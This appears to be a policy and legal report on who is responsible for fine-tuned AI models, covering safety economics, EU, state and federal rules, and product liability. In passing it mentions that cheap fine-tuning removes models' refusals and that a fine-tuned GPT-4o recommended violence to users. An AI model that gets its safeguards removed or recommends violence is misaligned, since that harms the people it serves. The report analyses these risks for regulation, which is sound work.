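A host can check requests and answers on its servers, block dangerous ones and close the accounts of people who repeatedly send dangerous requests. These controls are separate from the model's weights, so fine-tuning does not remove them. But they have to cover what the modified model might do, and a filter designed for general misuse may miss bad advice about privacy.

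A filter on one company's service does not carry over when the model runs elsewhere. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested K3 on Moonshot's own service, where a filter was active, and on another company's service, which ran the official weights without one. Two customers can therefore use the same model with different protection, and anyone who runs the weights on their own hardware can leave the filter out.

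Hosts still matter a great deal for open models, because most businesses cannot easily run a model with trillions of weights. If all the large hosts monitored their customers, someone who wanted to misuse such a model would need a lot of expensive hardware to run it themselves. Monitoring by hosts would not prevent the misuse of small models, and a host that attracts customers by monitoring them less could make it ineffective for large ones too.

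### How a weak safety rule can lower safety

Since several parties can contribute to safety, each may be tempted to leave the work to another. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, extend their earlier bargaining model to show how a rule can encourage this. The two parties now invest in safety instead of performance, which the base developer brings to *β₀* and the fine-tuner raises to *β₁*. Customers pay *r* for each unit of final safety, and *δ* is again the base developer's share of the revenue. The profits are

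*Base developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²*

*Fine-tuner: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²*

where *c₀* and *c₁* are the cost parameters, as before. If either party would lose money, it withdraws and there is no product.

Suppose *r* is 1, the parties split the revenue equally and both cost parameters are 0.25. Without any rule, each party profits most by adding one unit of safety, so final safety is 2. Each receives 1 in revenue and spends 0.25, for a profit of 0.75.

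Now suppose a regulator requires the fine-tuner to deliver a safety level of at least 1.6, which is below the product's current level of 2. The base developer now knows that the fine-tuner will have to reach 1.6 whatever happens. If it adds no safety itself, it spends nothing and receives half of 1.6, or 0.80, which is better than 0.75. The fine-tuner does all the safety work and earns only 0.16, but that is still better than withdrawing, so it stays and safety falls from 2 to 1.6.

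The table adds three other rules, using the same numbers.

| Minimum for base developer | Minimum for fine-tuner | Base developer adds | Fine-tuner adds | Final safety | Base developer earns | Fine-tuner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| None | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| None | 3 | 0.55 | 2.45 | 3 | 1.42 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
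| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In this example, a safety minimum for the fine-tuner alone lowers safety only if it is between 1.5 and 2. Below 1.5, the base developer earns more by carrying on as before. Above 2, safety rises, but the base developer does just enough to keep the fine-tuner from withdrawing and takes all the profit. Laufer and colleagues prove that in any such game where both parties receive part of the revenue, some minimum will lower safety. The range of harmful minimums is wider when the base developer's share is larger.

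Requiring the base developer to reach 1 prevents it from leaving all the work to the fine-tuner, and safety returns to 2. Stricter rules for both can even raise both profits, as the last row shows. Without such rules, each party pays the full cost of its own work but gets only half of the revenue, so both do too little. They might agree to do more, but once the base developer had done its part, the fine-tuner would gain by breaking the agreement. A rule that binds both prevents this. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

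### How far the result carries over

A single number can't fully describe real safety. Laufer and colleagues partly address this by adding performance as a second quality that customers pay for. In one simulation, a base developer supplies fine-tuners in three fields, and a safety minimum that applies only to the fine-tuners lowers safety in two of those fields. But their model still treats safety as one quantity, so a unit of safety from the fine-tuner can always replace a unit from the base developer.

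The base developer and the fine-tuner can each do safety work that the other cannot. A hospital that fine-tunes Moonshot's model cannot filter its pretraining data, and Moonshot cannot test how the hospital's letters treat patients' details. If the base developer does less because the law relies on the fine-tuner, some of the missing safety work may be impossible to replace. This strengthens the case for requiring each party to do the work that only it can do, and weakens the case for one overall minimum.

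The economic model also assumes that customers pay for safety. Hospitals will probably pay for an AI model that protects patients' privacy, because a leak would hurt the hospital. They have less reason to pay for one that cannot help someone else attack a power station. If customers pay nothing for a kind of safety, neither party in the economic model would provide it without a rule, so a weak rule cannot reduce any voluntary effort. The risk that a weak rule backfires therefore applies mainly to harms that customers care about.

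Fine-tuners may also be anonymous, especially when they download weights. If the fine-tuner in the example ignored the minimum of 1.6, a base developer that added nothing would end up with a product at safety level 1 and earn only 0.50, so it would do better to keep contributing. A rule that fine-tuners ignore is therefore useless, but it does not backfire in this way. The risk of backfiring is greatest when the fine-tuners are known businesses that the base developer can count on to comply, such as hospitals and banks.

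Anonymous fine-tuners usually pay the base developer nothing, so in this model it would have no reason to invest in safety. Moonshot still reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, so it had other reasons. Besides its stated principle, politics may have been one. Constantin notes that Moonshot was under pressure from Washington, and AsiaOne reports that China had proposed export controls on AI hacking tools the week before.

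Cheap fine-tuning also makes it cheap to repair a model's safety. Suppose the fine-tuner's cost parameter in the example falls to a tenth of its earlier value. Without a rule, the fine-tuner now adds 10 units of safety, for a total of 11, and the base developer stops contributing only if the minimum required of the fine-tuner is above 10.5. A weak rule then reduces safety by less than 5%, compared with up to 25% before.

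That is reassuring only for problems that more training can fix and that the fine-tuner knows about. Fifty examples repaired the privacy advice because Bakman and colleagues already knew what had gone wrong. Finding such problems requires tests, which are still expensive. A fine-tuner that has to search for unknown side effects may spend nearly as much on safety work as before, and the base developer's contribution is still worth protecting.

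## When a fine-tuner becomes the responsible provider under regulation

A law that gives base developers and fine-tuners separate safety duties must specify how large a change makes the fine-tuner responsible for the modified model. The EU judges changes to models by the computing they took, and changes to finished products by what the product is for. California and New York also use computing, but their threshold is so high that few fine-tuners will reach it.

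### The EU's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, which is usually the organisation that develops the model and puts it on the European market under its own name. The European Commission interprets these duties in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Under these guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can produce language, or images or video from text. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model is among the most capable and poses systemic risk, meaning it could cause serious, large-scale harm. Its provider has extra duties.

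The Act does not say when a fine-tuner becomes a provider. According to the European Commission, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator, the Commission compares the computing used for the modification with the computing used to train the original model. The fine-tuner becomes the provider of the modified model if

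*C_modification > C_original / 3*

A fine-tuner often does not know how much compute was used to train its base model. If it cannot reasonably be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, a fixed threshold applies instead. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) if the base model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ (about 3.3 × 10²²) if it does not.

The Commission set the main threshold relative to the base model's training compute so that it would treat large and small models alike. Training compute is proportional to active weights times tokens. Since the fine-tuner and the base developer train the same weights, a fine-tuner crosses the threshold by training on more than a third as many tokens as the base developer did. For Kimi K2, that would be about 5 trillion tokens.

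A fine-tuner that crosses the threshold must document only its own modification, for regulators on request and for businesses that build the model into their products. It also needs a copyright policy for the data it used and must publish a summary of those data. A company outside the EU must appoint a representative there. A fine-tuner that releases the modified model under a free and open-source licence needs only the copyright policy and the data summary.

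The duties are much heavier if the base model has systemic risk, and an open licence does not reduce them. The fine-tuner must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission's reason is that the base developer could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risk.

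A company can also become a provider without doing any model training. If a base developer has clearly excluded its model from the EU market, a business that builds the model into a product and sells that product there becomes the provider of the model.

Hosted fine-tuning makes it harder to tell who modified the model, because the host does the training. The Commission decides case by case who made the modification, and says that control of the weights may be an important factor. A customer of OpenAI's fine-tuning service, who never receives the weights, might not count as the modifier.

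The European Commission's guidelines are not legally binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. But the Commission says in its published answers to common questions that it will base enforcement on them. Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

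### From a $4 run to Composer 2

Training on 5,000 short examples takes about a millionth of the compute used to train Kimi K2. That is about 340,000 times below the one-third threshold and more than 10,000 times below even the lowest fallback threshold. The result is the same whether the examples teach a model to format letters or to stop refusing dangerous requests.

Cursor says it used about three times as much computing to train Composer 2 as was used to train the base model, which is nine times the threshold. If Cursor offers Composer 2 in the EU, it should be the model's provider there. Cursor could object that a coding model is not general-purpose, because the Commission exempts models with too narrow a range of abilities. That argument looks weak, because Composer 2 started as a general model and still works in ordinary language.

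It is less certain whether Composer 2 has systemic risk. Cursor's executive said the base model accounted for "about a quarter" of the total computing. If Kimi K2.5 took as much computing as Kimi K2, about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, then Cursor added about 9 × 10²⁴, for a total of about 1.2 × 10²⁵. This is not far above the threshold of 10²⁵, and the total would fall below it if the base model's share were more than 30%. But K2.5 is a later version of K2 and probably took more computing, so the true total is probably higher.

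It is also legally unclear whether Moonshot's computing counts toward Cursor's total. The Act refers to the cumulative computation used to train a model, which suggests that it does. However, the Commission's guidance on modifiers deals only with base models that already have systemic risk, and K2 was below the 10²⁵ threshold. If only Cursor's own training counts, the figure of 9 × 10²⁴ falls just short, but it would pass the threshold if K2.5 took at least 12% more computing than K2.

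Composer 2.5 is a clearer case. Cursor says it did 85% of the computing for that version. If the base was the same size, Cursor's share comes to 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, which is well over the threshold even without counting Moonshot's part.

A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is only presumed to match the most advanced models. Cursor could try to rebut that presumption, but it would have to supply the evidence. Composer 2 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on Cursor's own benchmark, so Cursor would have to point to weaknesses outside programming.

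Whether Thomson Reuters' final training run exceeds the threshold can depend on the fallback. The run took at most 185,000 chip-hours. At the rate assumed earlier for an H100, this is about 2.7 × 10²³ operations, and perhaps twice that on the newer chips the company used. If Alibaba used as much compute for the Qwen base model as Moonshot used for Kimi K2, the threshold is 10²⁴ and the run is below it. But if Thomson Reuters could not estimate Alibaba's figure, and the Qwen model had no systemic risk, the threshold would be 3.3 × 10²² and the run would be about eight times that.

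So a fine-tuner has good reason to find out how much computing was used to train its base model, and a base developer can spare its customers some duties by publishing the figure. The fallback threshold is less strict for systemic-risk models. Harvey's Tenet took about 3 × 10²³ operations by the same calculation. If Kimi K3 has systemic risk and Harvey cannot estimate the computing used to train it, Tenet is still about ten times below that threshold.

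### Measuring a change in behaviour by computing

The amount of computing used in fine-tuning is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Betley and colleagues needed only 6,000 examples to make GPT-4o recommend violence to some users. A firm that released such a model would normally have no duties under the one-third rule. But a firm that used a lot of computing to improve a model's Portuguese could become a provider even if the model were no more dangerous than before.

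The Commission's reasoning supports holding fine-tuners responsible above the computing threshold, but not exempting those below it. The Commission expects that a model modified with a third of the original computing power will differ significantly from the original, which is plausible. But the experiments on refusals and emergent misalignment show that a model modified with less may also differ significantly.

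The European Commission's general test is broader than its one-third compute threshold. Someone who trains the refusals out of a systemic-risk model has arguably changed its systemic risk significantly, regardless of how much compute the training used. The Commission calls the threshold "indicative", so it could treat such a person as a provider. Yet it says in its published answers that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and it equates those circumstances with crossing the threshold. A fine-tuner below the threshold who read both documents would reasonably expect not to be treated as a provider.

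A series of modifications could also fall outside the rule. If three companies modified a model in turn, each using 30% of the original training compute, they would nearly double the total without any of them crossing the threshold. Doing this deliberately to avoid paperwork would be expensive, but it could happen by accident when companies build on each other's models.

One reply is that computing is easy to check. The Stack's *Not sure if you’ve developed a general purpose AI model or not* quotes a Commission spokesperson who called the similar threshold of 10²³ operations a fairly straightforward criterion. A fine-tuner can calculate its computing in advance from the number of chips and planned hours. Under a rule based on behaviour, it would need to run expensive tests to find out whether the rule applied, and it might still miss the change that mattered. The argument is strong from the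 fine-tuner's point of view, but a regulator has a harder task because both the base developer's figure and the fine-tuner's may be private, as Composer 2 shows.

The threshold also spares small firms. The European Commission says it wants the vast majority of developers to be able to build on existing models without excessive burdens. If the paperwork took 40 hours at $100 an hour, it would cost $4,000, a thousand times the cost of the computing for the 5,000 examples. But that is a better argument for giving small firms light duties than for giving them none. A short list of standard safety tests might cost far less than full documentation and would reveal more about the model's behaviour.

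The base developer may also remain responsible for small changes. The provider of a systemic-risk model has to assess and reduce its risks for as long as the model is on the market. The Commission exempts the provider from foreseeing the effects of very large modifications, which implies that it should consider small ones, such as a cheap run that removes refusals. This division of work is sensible because the base developer can try such a run before releasing the weights. However, the duty doesn't cover base models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations.

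Defenders of the threshold can point out that the Act has separate rules for AI systems, the products built on models. These rules depend on how people use the product, so they can apply to a fine-tuner that did little training.

### When the use makes a fine-tuner responsible

The Act treats some uses as high-risk, including ranking job applicants, scoring people's creditworthiness and deciding which emergency patients to treat first. AI that serves as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, can also be high-risk. The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical records, arrange for human oversight and show that the system meets the Act's requirements before it goes into use.

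A fine-tuner that builds its own product on somebody else's model is normally the provider of that product, as the European Commission notes. Article 25 of the Act covers companies that take over or change an existing system. Such a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
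- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk

A change counts as a "substantial modification" here, regardless of how much computing it used, if the original provider did not plan for it in its assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose.

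Suppose a hospital buys an assistant that drafts discharge letters, a use that is probably not high-risk, and then uses it to decide which emergency patients a doctor should see first. The hospital becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it only rewrote the prompt. Article 25 therefore also applies to changes that involve no fine-tuning.

The original provider is then no longer responsible for that particular system, but it must cooperate and supply the information and technical access that the new provider needs. This duty partly answers the complaint that fine-tuners know too little about base models. However, the original provider can avoid the duty by stating clearly that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system, which leaves the fine-tuner without that help.

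These rules do not yet apply. EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, a fine-tuner below the one-third threshold has few duties under the Act, even if its product ranks patients or job applicants.

The delay is temporary, but the rules also leave a permanent gap. Someone who removes a model's refusals and publishes the weights without specifying a use is below the computing threshold and has not supplied a high-risk system. The rules for systems therefore answer the objection well for hospitals and employers, but poorly for modified models that people download for their own purposes.

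### SB 1047 and the state laws that followed

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, the most direct American attempt to regulate modified models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The final text covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. A company that fine-tuned one of these models would have had the same duties as the original developer if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

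Below that level, the modified model counted as a "derivative" of the original. The base developer had to take reasonable care that neither its own model nor the derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Every modified version of a covered model therefore had a responsible party, which is not true under the laws that followed. But developers of open-weight models would have had to answer for changes they could not control. Newsom objected on other grounds, writing that the bill went by a model's size and cost and ignored whether anyone was using it in a high-risk setting. The EU's threshold has drawn much the same criticism.

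California's current law, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as its stricter predecessor. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original training and any later fine-tuning by the developer.

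The better reading of the law is that it covers a fine-tuner only if the fine-tuner's own training passes 10²⁶ operations. The law places its duties on a "frontier developer", a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing to train the model. This condition would be almost pointless if fine-tuners could count the base developer's computing as their own, since anyone who made a small change to a frontier model would then be covered.

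Under SB 53, a frontier developer has to publish a report when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law does not define "substantially modified", but developers with annual revenue above $500 million have to explain in their published safety plans how they decide. OpenAI would therefore choose its own test for when a new version of a GPT model needs a new report. If another company modifies the model and is not itself a frontier developer, nobody has to report on the modified version.

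SB 53 could still make base developers take fine-tuners into account. It defines deploying a model as making it available to others for use, modification or certain other purposes. The largest developers have to assess whether deployment creates a foreseeable risk of catastrophe, so they should arguably consider how others might modify the weights. But SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and a model that leaks patients' details would fall far below that threshold.

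New York's RAISE Act now follows California's definitions. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original version also covered models distilled from a frontier model. It could have applied to some developers who copy a leading model's abilities this way. The amended version drops this provision and relies on computing power alone. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 and that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

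The text published by the New York State Legislature repeats California's rule on substantially modified versions. It also allows a large developer accused of causing harm to argue that someone else, who could well be a fine-tuner, was responsible. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The table applies these thresholds to the two main examples, assuming that Kimi K2.5 took as much computing as Kimi K2.

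| Law | When it covers a fine-tuner | 5,000 short examples | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as the Commission interprets it | Uses more than a third of the base model's computing | 340,000 times below | Nine times above |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Uses 3 × 10²⁵ operations on a covered model | 10 million times below | Three times below, and the base model is too small |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Uses more than 10²⁶ operations itself | 35 million times below | 11 times below |

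Cursor may still come under the state laws through its next model, but as a base developer rather than a fine-tuner. The Decoder reported that the company was training the model from scratch with ten times the computing. If that means ten times as much as Composer 2 or 2.5 used, the total would be between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 2 × 10²⁶ operations.

### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major proposals for regulating frontier AI that members of Congress had in early December 2026. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The comparison describes no separate test for fine-tuners in any of them. Each bill's effect on modified models would depend on how it defines a developer and a new model.

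Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. If modified versions also needed approval, every fine-tuner of such a model would have to apply for it. If modified versions were exempt, someone could change an approved model's behaviour without any review. A workable rule would have to fall between these extremes, for instance by approving a model together with a list of permitted changes.

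Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the original version scaled duties to the developer's size. This would spare most fine-tuners, however much they changed a model. A start-up that removed the safeguards from a leading open-weight model would probably be exempt, though a large company that only changed the model's layout might not be.

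The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, is the strictest proposal. Government evaluators inside AI companies would test models before the companies used or released them. This suits a base developer, which has a few important releases a year, but the government could not place evaluators with thousands of fine-tuners. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that "their models" take against third parties, so once someone else had modified a model, liability would depend largely on whose model it counted as.

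Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start after 18 months. One sponsor says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) that the sponsors are still seeking comments on the text, so they have time to settle the question. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so California's and New York's definitions could still matter whatever Congress does.

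### Options for regulating fine-tuners

Williams and colleagues consider three approaches in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*. Governments can regulate fine-tuners directly, require base developers to reduce the risks of later modification, or use other tools, such as voluntary guidance and clearer rules on how existing liability law applies to fine-tuners.

Regulating fine-tuners directly applies the rules to the party that changed the model. However, Williams and colleagues warn that this could be impractical and discourage innovation, because fine-tuners are numerous, varied and increasing. Lowering the EU's threshold would not solve this. To include a run on 5,000 examples, the Commission would have to cut the threshold from a third of the computing used to train the original model to about a millionth, and it would then regulate almost everyone who fine-tunes. A hospital fine-tuning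 a model to format letters and a person fine-tuning one to remove its refusals may use the same amount of computing, so no computing threshold can separate them.

A rule aimed directly at behaviour would need some other trigger, such as deliberate weakening of safeguards or a modified model having many users. A rule about deliberate weakening would not cover the hospital, but it would also miss accidental damage, and a regulator would have to prove intent. A rule based on the number of users is easier to apply and would concentrate on models that can affect many people, but it would miss a dangerous model that only a few people use.

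Under the second approach, the base developer might have to restrict how others modify its model. A developer that hosts the fine-tuning can do this on its own service, but one that publishes the weights has to act before release. If the duty is strict, keeping the weights private may be the only safe choice. Fine-tuners would then have fewer base models to choose from, and closed developers could charge more.

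Guidance is the cheapest option and would help the many fine-tuners who want to act responsibly but do not know what to test for. A hospital, for example, could use a standard set of privacy questions. Guidance would have no effect on people who want a model without safeguards.

Williams and colleagues expect that regulating base developers will be necessary, and think regulating fine-tuners directly may also be justified where they can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Fine-tuners can often do this with open weights, at least when the safeguards are inside the model, since Maiwald and colleagues estimated that undoing a data filter cost less than $100. By that standard, there is a good case for placing some direct duties on people who modify the most capable open models. These duties would be hardest to enforce against anonymous fine-tuners, so a regulator might do better to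 place part of the duty on the companies that host modified models and the sites that distribute them, which are fewer and easier to find.

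## Who pays when a modified model causes harm

A regulator can fine a company for breaking a safety rule, but the fine does not compensate the person the model harmed. That person has to claim damages under liability law, which determines who must pay. A fine-tuner far below the EU's one-third threshold may still be liable.

### Negligence, defects and causes

Suppose a software firm fine-tunes a base model to write discharge letters and sells it to hospitals. One letter lists the adult dose of a drug for a child, the parents follow it, and the child falls seriously ill.

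The family could sue the firm for negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. They would have to prove that the firm owed them that care, that it was careless (perhaps it never tested the model on children's letters), and that the carelessness caused the illness. If the firm had tested its model properly, it would probably owe no damages.

Under strict product liability, the maker pays if a defect in its product caused harm, however careful the maker was. A product is defective, roughly, if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. The defect usually counts as a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it, so the firm would not be liable if the child would have reacted just as badly to the correct dose.

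The base developer in this example is a component supplier, because it made a part that another firm built into a product. A supplier's liability is usually narrower than the final manufacturer's, because the manufacturer can put a sound part into a badly designed product.

### What the EU's new law covers

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), requires member states to impose strict liability for defective products, including software, whether customers download it or use it over the internet. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, list AI systems as an example of software and treat their providers as manufacturers.

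The recitals also state that information, such as e-books or "the mere source code of software", is not a product. The developer of an open-weight model might argue that its weights are only information, because they do nothing until a program runs them. The argument is weaker once a fine-tuner has built the weights into a product, since the Directive's definition of a component includes intangible items.

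Victims can claim under the Directive for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. They can also claim for damage to property not used solely for work, and for the loss of private data such as deleted photographs. Financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not qualify on their own. The child's family could therefore claim, but a patient whose details the model leaked or a job applicant whom a model unfairly rejected could not. The patient and the applicant would have to rely on data protection law, discrimination law or ordinary negligence.

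The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 and that members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 over whether to revive it. Socialists and Greens want a new liability law, while the centre-right considers the AI Act sufficient.

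The new rules apply to products that reach the EU market or enter service there after 8 December 2026. The EU corrected this date in May 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", which would have left products launched on that day under neither law, because the old law covers only products launched before 9 December.

Older base models will complicate this for some years. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, so any claim against Moonshot over those weights probably falls under the old 1985 law. If another company fine-tunes them and launches its product in 2027, the new law applies to that company. The difference could matter because it was disputed whether software counted as a product under the old law (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

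### Who counts as the maker

A company is a manufacturer if it develops a product or sells one under its own name. Cursor did both with Composer 2. A hospital that tunes a model for its own staff may also qualify, because the definition includes organisations that develop products for their own use, and the law can apply to products made for publicly funded services.

A separate rule covers changes to somebody else's product. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. If safety law already defines a substantial modification, as the AI Act does for high-risk systems, that definition applies. Otherwise a modification is substantial if it meets both of these conditions:

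- it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the maker's original risk assessment did not foresee
- it creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or increases the risk

Neither condition mentions computing power, so a $4 training run could meet both. The Commission's one-third rule interprets a different law, though a fine-tuner might argue that it sets the threshold for AI models.

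Under the first condition, a base developer that tests how its model behaves after someone trains away its refusals has foreseen that change. The change may then not be a substantial modification, so the person who made it may not count as a manufacturer under this rule. A company that sells the result under its own name is still a manufacturer in the ordinary way.

It is also unclear when a modification is outside the original maker's control. The definition of control includes changes the maker carries out, authorises or consents to. When OpenAI fine-tunes its own model for a customer, the change is plainly within OpenAI's control. But Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.5 expressly lets people modify the model. On a literal reading of the definition, Moonshot has consented to every modification and could be liable for any resulting defects.

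Moonshot could respond by citing a European Union recital, under which a maker does not consent to someone connecting its product to another merely by making this possible or failing to forbid it. But a licence that expressly permits changes goes further than that, and the recital covers connecting products, not modifying them. Until a court rules on this, developers of open-weight models cannot be sure that they are free of responsibility for how others modify them.

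### Defences, proof and open source

A component maker is not liable if the defect came from the finished product's design or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer. Someone who counts as a manufacturer only because they substantially modified a product is not liable if the defect relates to a part the modification did not affect.

Any maker can also escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it launched the product. This defence does not cover defects that come from software or missing safety updates still within the maker's control. A host that can update a tuned model at any time will therefore find the defence hard to use. A developer of downloaded weights can publish a corrected version but cannot install it for users, and whether that counts as control is unsettled.

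In most countries a maker can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the best knowledge available anywhere. The maker's own knowledge is irrelevant. This defence is weak for problems that researchers have already published, such as models that stop refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless data.

The family must still prove a defect, damage and causation, but the Directive makes this easier. A court can order the firm to disclose its tests and training records, and must presume a defect if the firm fails to comply. The court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, so a breach of the AI Act's rules could help a victim win damages. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the family only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely, without having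 to explain how the neural network works.

If the software firm and the base developer are both liable, the family can claim the whole sum from either. Whichever pays can then seek a contribution from the other. The family normally has three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and who is responsible, and no more than ten years from the product's launch. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period.

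Free and open-source software is exempt only if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so giving it away is not enough. The Allen Institute, a non-profit, has a good case for exempting Olmo 3. Alibaba also gives Qwen models away, but it sells hosting for them, so a court might well consider the release commercial. Januschewsky, an Austrian app developer, doubts that a free tool on a company's website would be exempt. The recitals describe free and open-source software as having openly shared source code, and courts will have to decide whether weights published without the training data fit that description.

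A business that builds exempt software into a product it sells is liable for the software's defects, but the volunteer who wrote the software is not.

### National laws

All 27 member states had to pass national laws implementing the Directive by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another 12 countries had draft laws, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

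Germany passed its law on 8 October and published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. The law applies from 9 December and expressly includes AI systems (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria had a ministry draft but no government bill as of 4 December. An EU directive does not by itself create duties between private parties, so if a country is late, its old law will still govern most claims. Courts must, however, interpret that law in line with the Directive as far as they can.

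The new laws will differ less between countries than most national laws do, because the Directive generally forbids rules stricter or looser than its own. But it lets countries remove the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. Finland will continue to exclude this defence and Germany will continue to allow it, so a fine-tuner could be liable in Finland but not in Germany for a new kind of side effect that nobody could have discovered.

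### American law on parts and later changes

Product liability in the US is mostly state law, and much of it comes from court decisions. Many states follow section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential 1965 summary of those decisions. The section applies to businesses that sell a defective product if it reaches the user "without substantial change in the condition in which it is sold".

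That condition gives manufacturers a defence when someone alters a product after sale. New York's highest court applied the defence in *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), where a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastics machine and a worker injured his hand. The court held that the machine's maker was not liable for a defective design. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), someone had removed the guard from a meat grinder. The court held that a maker may still have a duty to warn about the danger of removing a guard, even if the removal defeats a design claim.

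If courts apply these cases to AI, a base developer may not have to pay for harm its model causes after another firm has trained away the model's refusals. It may still have to warn fine-tuners that even harmless training can weaken refusals. Other states give more weight to whether the maker could have foreseen the change. This is less favourable to base developers, because people remove refusals so often that a developer could expect it.

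Under the component-parts rule, a supplier is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if the component was sound but the supplier was substantially involved in integrating it into the finished product, and the integration created the defect. A supplier is normally not liable just for supplying a sound component to a firm that misuses it.

Both rules apply only to products. American courts have generally refused to treat words and ideas as products, so a reader cannot bring a product liability claim against a publisher over a dangerous idea in a book. Courts disagree about apps and websites, which deliver words but also have features that someone designed.

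### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The leading American ruling on these questions concerns Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play characters. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, died by suicide in 2024 after months of intense conversations with its chatbots. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which makes the app, along with the company's two founders and Google.

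The founders of Character Technologies had built an earlier chatbot model at Google. Garcia alleged that the model behind Character.AI also began there, and that Google later supplied the chips and cloud services it needed. In August 2024 Google licensed the company's model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired the founders.

In May 2025 the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed nearly all of Garcia's claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to continue. The court had to assume at that stage that her allegations were true, so it did not decide whether they were.

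Google argued that it had not supplied any part of the app. The court agreed that Google would not be a component supplier if Character Technologies had used technology similar to what Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that Google had contributed its own intellectual property and AI technology, and that the app could not have existed without Google's computing services. If true, this could make Google liable as a component manufacturer that substantially participated in integrating its component into the app. The court contrasted this with an earlier case in which a supplier had only helped a car company design seats.

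This reasoning suggests that a base developer does not become a component supplier by publishing a research paper, but might by publishing weights, because the fine-tuner builds those weights into its product. The court's emphasis on computing services also suggests that a developer that hosts the fine-tuning is more exposed to liability than one that only publishes the weights.

The judge also let Garcia claim that Google had knowingly assisted wrongdoing. This claim requires actual knowledge, and to show it Garcia relied on internal Google research about the dangers of such models. It also requires substantial assistance. Ordinary services that anyone can buy do not qualify, but Google had allegedly tailored its services to the company's needs. A host that receives specific warnings about a customer's model and keeps giving that customer special help could face a similar claim.

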